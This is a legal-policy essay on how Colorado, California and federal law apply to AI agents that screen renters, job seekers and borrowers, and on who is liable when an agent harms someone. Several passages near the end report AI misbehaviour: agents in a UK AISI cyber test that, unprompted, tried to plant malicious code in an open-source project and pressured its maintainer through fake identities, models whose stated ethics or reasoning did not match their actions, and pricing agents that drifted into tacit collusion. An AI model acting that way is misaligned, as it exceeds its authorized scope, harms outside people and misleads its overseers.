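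Colorado's rules also fit best where a person reads the software's output. Under both standards proposed in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output was presumed to influence a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it or if the software had screened what the decision-maker saw. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says this fits most screening tools in applicant tracking systems. According to Staney, the presumption adopted in November requires the firm to have reviewed the output. It may therefore not cover a landlord who never reviews it.

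That gap matters less when the agent's output is the only factor, because the attorney general can then prove influence directly. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law gives an example in which software is the "sole basis" for charging a tenant a $2,500 deposit when others paid as little as $1,500. In another, a bank's software alone sends a credit card debt to collections, which is plainly an act. The firm must give notice in both cases.

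### Exclusions that can remove a step

The act's exclusions are a bigger problem, because a landlord can apply them to one step at a time. The law firm ZwillGen lists scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage among them, but the statute excludes these processes only if they do not materially influence who is eligible or selected. A landlord might say that answering 400 texts and booking 90 viewings falls within the exclusions, but choosing which 90 people get a viewing is selection, even if finding a time for each of them is scheduling.

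The exclusions for "differentiated product recommendations", advertising, marketing and search have no such limit. If the agent tells families with children that they might prefer the landlord's building in Aurora, it has recommended a product, so Colorado's new law may not apply, although steering families elsewhere is an old form of illegal housing discrimination. An employer could similarly argue that its agent is doing a "search" when it looks through online profiles.

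The exclusion for fraud prevention can also exempt a step the agent takes. If the agent rejects an honest applicant because an unusual pay stub looks fake, the landlord can argue that it owes no notice. The law also doesn't cover a recruiting agent that signs up couriers as independent contractors.

Two exclusions that seem to fit AI agents probably do not help this landlord. The exclusion for tools that only summarize or route information depends on human review, and this agent acts without any. The exclusion for general chatbots does not apply because a landlord who tells the agent to find reliable tenants has configured it for consequential decisions, regardless of the model maker's use policy. The chatbot exclusion would cover an assistant that only answers questions about parking and pets.

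The table applies Colorado's law to each step. The entries on reasons follow the August draft.

| Step | Decision? | Adverse outcome? | Notice afterward? | Reason? | Record? | What could a person review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people stop answering | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not | What was missing, if a notice is due | Not clearly required | The questions |
| Agent drops 160 | Probably | Disputed | If the lapse is a denial | If a notice is due | If the law covers the step | The conversation |
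| Agent orders 50 reports | A step toward one | No | No | No | The order, if relevant to a later decision | Whether the report is accurate |
| Agent refuses 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The application and report |
| Agent doubles eight deposits | Yes | Probably | Yes, if adverse | Yes, if adverse | Yes | The terms others received |

The entry for the doubled deposits is only "probably" because the act compares a person's terms with those offered to "similarly situated consumers". An agent that negotiates every lease separately may leave no standard terms for comparison. The August example helps tenants because the $2,500 deposit required a notice even though it was within the range that other tenants had paid.

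### Reasons and records

A landlord can trace a scoring model's number back to its inputs. A language model may simply write its next message, leaving the landlord no obvious way to learn why it dropped someone except to ask it, and its answer may be wrong. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but the August draft requires the principal reasons to be accurate, so copying the agent's explanation into a notice is risky.

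The landlord could run a better test by changing only the enquirer's rental history, rerunning the conversation 50 times and counting the viewing offers. This test requires the full conversation, the agent's instructions, the model version and the list of vacancies on that day. Colorado's duty to keep records does not expressly mention conversations.

An agent with access to the web may also consult different sources for each person, which makes it harder to name every source, a requirement of the October draft. Crenshaw adds that a firm that did not hold the data itself had 15 days to list every third party that did, which the Chamber considers too little time to trace them all. The objection is reasonable for data that passed through several brokers, but weaker for an agent's own searches, which software can log automatically.

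The landlord may use an agent that a vendor runs. The Department of Law acknowledged in its notice that the act does not explicitly address firms that rely on vendor-operated software, and asked whether vendors should have to help answer requests for data and correction. The August draft partly addressed the supply chain by requiring a company that builds its product on another developer's covered software to obtain that developer's documentation and pass it on. But the maker of a general-purpose model may not have to provide that documentation, which would leave the company with none to pass on.

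### California's threshold

California's privacy rules exempt many tools that only advise people, but they fit fairly well with agents that act alone, because those agents replace human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency confirms in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, that the rules apply to AI used this way.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that would "execute a decision", but the agency dropped those words. A landlord whose written rule denies viewings to anyone with an eviction in the past three years can therefore argue that a person made the decision and the agent applying the rule only executed it. The argument fails if the landlord tells the agent to "find reliable tenants", because that instruction leaves the judgment to the agent.

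The rules also apply only to significant decisions. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* describes a significant decision as one that results in the provision or denial of housing, employment, independent contracting work or certain other services. California therefore covers the couriers whom Colorado leaves out. It is less certain whether California covers the 160, because they lost a viewing, and that results in a denial of housing only if the landlord rents exclusively to people who have had one.

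If the California rules apply, they help people earlier than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the business must give notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. An agent that asks about income in its first message would have to give notice in or before that message, and the notice would have to explain how the business would decide if the person opted out. Under Colorado's law, a prominent general notice near the conversation is enough.

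The landlord could avoid the California rules by having a qualified employee analyze the agent's choices. Reading all 250 finished conversations at three minutes each would take about 12 and a half hours, a reasonable amount of time for filling 20 apartments. It would also give the 160 people left off the list of 90 a real second look. An employee who approves only the list has not analyzed the other 160.

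### How older laws treat silence

The Fair Housing Act applies even without a formal decision or application. It forbids a landlord from refusing to negotiate with someone because of race, or from falsely telling them for that reason that an apartment is not available to view. If the agent drops people because of race, the Act protects the 160.

Fair housing groups can also test the agent directly. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about vacancies could sue even though she never meant to rent. A group could send an agent matched inquiries under different names, but it would need many because a language model's answers vary. If about half of inquiries lead to a viewing, it would take about 800 inquiries under each set of names for a gap of five percentage points to reach two standard errors.

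The Fair Credit Reporting Act's duties fit what an agent does well. For tenants, its definition of adverse action includes an "action taken or determination" against their interests in a transaction they started. The act also limits when the agent may order a consumer report. In a 1998 letter about car dealers, the FTC's staff said that a customer who only asks about prices has not started a transaction that justifies one. An agent that ordered reports on all 400 people at their first message would probably break the law, even if the purpose was only to be thorough.

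But the act requires a notice only for decisions that rely on a report. If the agent relied on reports for all its later refusals and higher deposits, 38 people would get a notice. Including the 160 people it dropped before ordering reports, the agent turned away or charged more to 198 people, so 19% of them would get a notice. Dropping people before ordering reports saves the landlord both the cost of the reports and the duty to send notices.

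Credit law has a similar gap. Regulation B does not help renters, because a federal appeals court held in 2005 that an ordinary residential lease is not credit. But a lender's agent could handle 400 inquiries about car loans in the same way. Under the official commentary, an inquiry becomes an application when the lender evaluates the person's information, decides to decline, and tells the person so. If the agent evaluates the information and does not reply, the lender can argue that there was no application and so no duty to give reasons.

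People who have applied for credit are better protected than those who have not. If an application is incomplete, the lender must either send a decision or say what is missing within 30 days. Colorado's August draft had a similar rule for adverse outcomes caused by missing information. The CFPB's narrower rule on discouraging borrowers would still cover an agent that texts "people like you rarely qualify", but apparently not one that answers some people more slowly.

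Colorado's 2019 law on rental applications may help the 160 more than the state's new statute. It defines an application as any information, written or oral, that a prospective tenant submits to get a lease, and it requires landlords to give written reasons for denying one. Answers to an agent's questions about income fit that definition, but the landlord would owe reasons only if a court treated silence as a denial.

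Insurance law addresses failure to respond more directly. Most states have adopted versions of a model act on unfair claims practices, which requires insurers to acknowledge messages about a claim promptly and to accept or deny coverage within a reasonable time after investigating. The drafters wrote these rules for adjusters who ignored letters, but an insurer also breaks them if its AI agent routinely lets claims lapse, even if the agent never makes a decision.

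### One policy or 400 conversations

People who think old law extends easily to agents can point out that an agent leaves more evidence than a leasing clerk who forgets to return calls. It also gives plaintiffs a common practice to challenge. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women largely because local managers had made their own choices about pay and promotion. One agent handling all 400 inquiries under one set of instructions looks much more like a single policy. Notices also become easy to send. The August draft allowed delivery by text message, so an agent that can text questions to 400 people can text an explanation to 160 of them.

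Skeptics reply that an agent can do serious harm through steps that are each too small to challenge. Suppose Black renters succeed at 93% of the rate for white renters at each of four steps: finishing the questions, getting a viewing, winning approval and receiving the standard terms. Each step would pass the four-fifths rule used in hiring, but the combined ratio is 0.93⁴, or about 0.75, which would fail it.

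The landlord could not detect the problem from its own records. If 125 Black and 125 white renters finish the questions, and the agent offers viewings to 34.7% of the Black renters and 37.3% of the white renters, the gap is 2.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 6.1, too small to distinguish from chance. If a vendor ran the same agent for 500 such landlords and compared renters within each landlord's records, the same gap would be more than nine standard errors.

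Disparate impact law can partly address small disparities that build up over an agent's many steps, since a court can sometimes treat a whole hiring process as one practice. Tenants must identify a policy that causes the disparity, and the agent's model and instructions could plausibly count as one. But the rights to notice, reasons and review each apply to a single outcome for one person, so an applicant who is 7% less likely to advance at each of four steps gets no notice of that disadvantage.

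The skeptics are therefore right about procedural duties but mostly wrong about prohibitions. AI agents do not weaken the ban on discrimination, but they make it easier for a firm to turn people away before it owes them the duties that would help them notice discrimination.

### Agents that apply for people

Applicants use agents too. Several services fill in job applications automatically, and The New York Times reported in June 2025 that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier. If renters' agents each wrote to 50 listings instead of five, the Denver landlord might get 4,000 inquiries for the same 20 apartments. Nearly everyone would be turned down however fair the software was, and a notice would mean little to a renter who hadn't personally chosen the apartment.

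Firms will try to filter out automated applications, and Colorado's act may not cover the filters because it excludes spam filtering and fraud prevention. An employer that discards suspected bot applications could claim either exclusion, even if the filter wrongly catches people who write formulaic English. Title VII would still apply if the filter discriminated. A ban on agents could harm disabled people who need one to complete an inaccessible form, and the Americans with Disabilities Act may require the employer to make an exception.

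Regulation B defines an application as a request made under the lender's own procedures. A lender whose procedures bar automated submissions could also argue that it never received an application and so does not have to give reasons for refusing credit.

An applicant's agent may also have trouble using the rights Colorado gives applicants. Under the August draft, a firm had to check that a request for correction or review came from the person or a legally authorized guardian. The draft did not mention other representatives, so a landlord might reject a request that a renter's agent sent alone. The draft barred identity checks on requests for the software's name, version and data sources, so an agent could easily collect that information. California lets consumers authorize a person or business to make many privacy requests for them. This might cover the company that runs the agent, but not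 the program itself.

### Which duties need new rules or new law

Many duties apply to AI agents as written, including the bans on discrimination in housing, hiring and credit, the limits on ordering consumer reports, and the notice a firm must give after acting on one. A lender that uses an agent must still give reasons for refusing a completed application, and an insurer must still answer claims. Colorado's notice before use should cover all 400 people, and its notice after an adverse outcome should cover the 30 refusals and probably the eight higher deposits.

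Agencies could extend several other duties by rule, without a new statute. Colorado's attorney general could presume material influence whenever no person reviewed the agent's choice. The attorney general could also add an example in which someone answers every question, hears nothing for 14 days and is then entitled to the notice. That would supply the missing date, though landlords might argue that it stretches the word "decision". Another rule could list conversations and instructions among the records a firm must keep. California's agency could specify whether losing a viewing counts as a denial of housing. The CFPB could treat silence after an evaluation as a refusal, though its current leadership is unlikely to. Bank regulators left agentic AI out of their model-risk guidance and could put it back.

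Legislatures would have to act where a statute excludes the conduct or creates no right. Colorado's attorney general cannot use a rule to remove the exclusion for product recommendations or extend the law to independent contractors. Job applicants generally have no federal right to be told why they were rejected, and a rule cannot create one for people whom a recruiting agent never contacted. Finding a gap that builds up over four steps requires comparing results for the whole process across many customers. Usually only the vendor can make that comparison, and neither Colorado's law nor any federal statute clearly requires it to do so.

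## Who answers when an AI agent does harm?

Suppose the Denver landlord's AI agent texts a renter that she has a one-year lease from March 1 at $1,500 a month, so she gives up her old apartment. The agent has also promised the unit to someone else, who moves in first. The renter spends $3,000 on a hotel and storage while she looks for another apartment.

At least four parties contributed to her loss. The leasing manager told the agent to fill the building by March. The landlord let the agent make offers. A vendor built the agent, and another company made the language model inside it.

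| Party | What it could foresee | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing manager | That a vague goal with a deadline leaves choices to the software | Some mistakes, by giving narrower instructions |
| Landlord | Some mistakes, from its own complaints and vacancy records | This promise, by having a person approve every offer |
| Vendor | How often the agent errs, from all its customers' conversations | The same mistake everywhere, by checking offers against the vacancy list |
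| Model maker | That the model sometimes states falsehoods, though perhaps not that landlords use it | Some errors, through training and testing, but not a double booking it cannot see |

### Contracts that software makes

The renter's best claim is probably for breach of contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 has been adopted by every state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The landlord is therefore probably bound by the text message and owes the renter her foreseeable losses.

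The act barely addresses mistakes the program makes. If a renter types the wrong move-in date, she can cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct it and she reports the error promptly. A firm has no matching right when its program makes a mistake. Under ordinary contract law, the landlord could probably get out of an offer of $150 a month, because the renter had reason to know it was an error, but not an offer of $1,350.

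Courts find it harder to assign responsibility when software is on both sides of a deal. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court ruled against it in 2020. The court decided whether the trader who gained had known of the mistake by looking at what the trader's programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but when a language model offers a price, nobody at the landlord or the vendor chose it.

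### Why agency law fits software badly

Agency law governs people who act for others and presumes that the agent is a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The judge in the Workday case could call Workday an agent of employers because it is a company, and so a legal person.

If the law treats software as an instrument, a firm could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program that makes the same mistakes. An employer must pay for a careless act that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee well. Suppose a landlord's leasing clerk carelessly tells a renter that an old eviction will not matter. The renter pays to end her current lease, and the landlord then refuses her because of the eviction. The landlord is liable because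 its clerk was careless. If an AI agent sends the same message, there is no careless employee, and the renter may have to prove that the landlord itself was careless in choosing or supervising the software.

In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed judging a program's conduct by objective standards, since programs have no intentions that a court could examine, and holding the people and companies behind the program responsible.

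### Negligence and product liability

Under negligence law, the renter must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. Under a classic test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose the agent makes a false promise in one of every 10,000 conversations, and each false promise costs a renter $3,000. A landlord whose agent has 400 conversations a month causes an expected monthly loss of $120. If checking the agent's offers would take $200 worth of a person's time each month, the landlord is not careless for skipping the check. But a vendor with 500 such landlords handles 200,000 conversations a month, which produce about 20 false promises and $60,000 in losses. If an automatic check would cost the vendor $5,000 a month, leaving it out is careless.

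The test points to the vendor, but the renter may not be able to recover damages from the vendor. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract or special relationship. She would also need the vendor's error records to prove her case.

Claims against the model maker are even harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after a journalist received a ChatGPT response that falsely described the host as facing an embezzlement claim. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors, and rejected the argument that offering a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.

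Product liability can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. But product liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it offers little to someone who lost an apartment or a job. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly include software, but they do not allow claims for financial loss or discrimination alone.

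### Laws that bar blaming the software

The best-known attempt to blame the software came from Air Canada. In November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight for his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline refused the discount. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

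The ruling concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information about the airline's own policy and does not bind US courts. It gives little guidance on an agent that takes a step nobody expected.

California has since barred the airline's argument. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prohibits a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers all four parties in the renter's case if they are sued in California.

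The California statute probably changes little. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had won with such a defense, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would likely have reached the same result without the statute. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about an AI system, but the final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault.

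A landlord cannot argue that the agent acted alone, but it can still make the more plausible argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that courts may struggle with this issue, because systems that learn can behave in ways their developers and users do not expect.

Colorado's version, section 6-1-1707(9) of the state's new law, applies from January 1, 2027. A firm that breaks the law cannot defend itself by pointing out that software made or influenced the decision. The rule covers regulators' cases as well as private suits, and it applies to hospitals and health plans, which are exempt from most of the act. Unlike California's law, it covers only consequential decisions. It also mentions federal liability, although a state legislature cannot change the defenses a federal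 statute allows.

Neither law gives an injured person a new claim. The renter must still find an existing one, such as breach of contract or discrimination.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the user as the actor

The most important US ruling on AI agents so far concerns Comet, a browser sold by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can find and buy things for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which analyze them and send back instructions on where to go next. The user's browser, not Perplexity's server, communicates with the store.

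Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block them, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a trial judge barred Perplexity from using its agents in the store and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused that order and then canceled it on August 4.

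The appeals court reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and that "whoever" means a person. The assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user had gained access with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

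McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling also depended on the product's design. If an agent searches job seekers' profiles from a vendor's servers, that might count as access by the vendor, so who is responsible for the same task could depend on which computer sends the request.

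If the user is the one acting, the user may also be the one who gets sued. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who could face contract claims. A renter could be in the same position after using an agent to fill in forms on a listing site that bans automated access, and probably wouldn't have read the site's terms.

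Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 21 the company filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can show that the product works differently than the judges believed, it could undermine the basis of the August ruling. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, for violating its conditions of use.

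### Can anyone predict or trace what an agent does?

Outsiders know little about how developers test their agents. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined public documents on 30 prominent agents for the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23. The developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a landlord choosing among agents could not have compared them. Most of the agents depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a flaw in one model can appear in many products.

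AI agents can make odd mistakes when they buy and sell. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It sold goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who pressed for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Newer models make fewer such errors, but if an agent told a renter to send her deposit to a nonexistent account, she would still need to know who owed her the money.

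Other experiments found tendencies that a firm could predict. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, agents shopping for customers strongly favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering a better product. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went, so whoever writes an instruction may have little idea of its effect until someone tests it.

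This evidence weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent's conduct. A negligence claim usually requires that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact event. A vendor can run 10,000 test conversations to estimate how often its agent will make false promises to renters, even if it cannot predict which renters will receive them.

A harder case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing agents' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. Nobody had told them to attack the project, and the institute says no harm resulted. According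 to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A landlord or small employer would probably have no security team.

In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had done this. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A firm therefore cannot rely on an agent's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test, which makes their better results harder to interpret.

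The test conditions were deliberately permissive, so the incident does not show how often a leasing agent would act this way. It does, however, give firms notice of the risk. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes the institute's statement that agents can "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope". A company that has read this and gives a similar agent unrestricted internet access will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable.

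### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm its agent causes, no matter how careful the firm was. The renter would recover her $3,000 even if the error rate was one in 10,000 and every precaution cost more than it saved. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to consider whether to use an agent for a task at all, a question courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

The main objection to making firms pay for any harm their AI agents do is that many lawful decisions harm someone. An employer that rejects 590 of 600 applicants has, in the ordinary sense, harmed 590 people, but few people would say it should compensate them all. A workable rule has to define which harms are wrongful. One solution is to make the firm liable whenever the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 took a similar approach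 for developers of advanced AI models.

This narrower rule seems the best of the liability proposals because it relies on definitions courts already use and removes the advantage of replacing a clerk with a program. It works less well for intentional discrimination, since a court cannot question software about its motives. Small landlords could also object to paying for flaws they had no way to find. They could try to recover the money from the vendor, but standard contracts often cap what a vendor owes.

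### Compulsory insurance

A right to compensation does little for an injured person if the start-up that owes it has no money. Legislators could require insurance for firms that deploy agents, as most states do for drivers.

However, some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, so requiring coverage now might leave small firms unable to buy it at a reasonable price. Many losses could also occur at once, which rarely happens with cars. If a faulty update to one vendor's agent cost each of 500 landlords $40,000 in the same month, the total would be $20 million.

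### Agent identifiers

In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent and who operates it, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A text from a landlord's AI agent might name the landlord, the vendor and the software version, so the renter would know whom to complain to.

The dispute over shopping agents is partly about whether they identify themselves. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes similar complaints about Meta's agent, which Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing.

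A label that identifies an AI agent also makes the agent easy to block. According to Jones Day, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. Employers and landlords could also use labels to reject everyone who applies through an agent, including disabled applicants who need one. A dishonest operator could omit the label or copy someone else's unless websites checked it against a cryptographic signature. Even an accurate label identifies the operator but doesn't establish who was at fault.

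### Activity logs

Logs would help establish who was at fault. A useful log would include the conversation, the agent's settings, and any outside data or tools the agent used. In the renter's case, the landlord and the vendor could each blame the other if there were no log. A log might show that the landlord's vacancy list was out of date, which points to the landlord, or that the list was correct and the agent ignored it, which points to the vendor.

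Firms object that logs contain sensitive information about applicants and give opposing lawyers evidence. The privacy concern is serious, because a thief could exploit 400 conversations about income, family and past evictions. Limiting access and setting a fixed deletion date would reduce the risk. The risk of lawsuits is a weaker objection, since firms already have to keep many hiring and lending records that can be used against them.

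A log also shows what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. But the renter only needs to know that the agent promised her apartment to someone else and which firm could have stopped it. If a legislature required logs, it could let courts presume that missing records would have supported her account, so that a landlord or vendor would gain nothing by deleting them.
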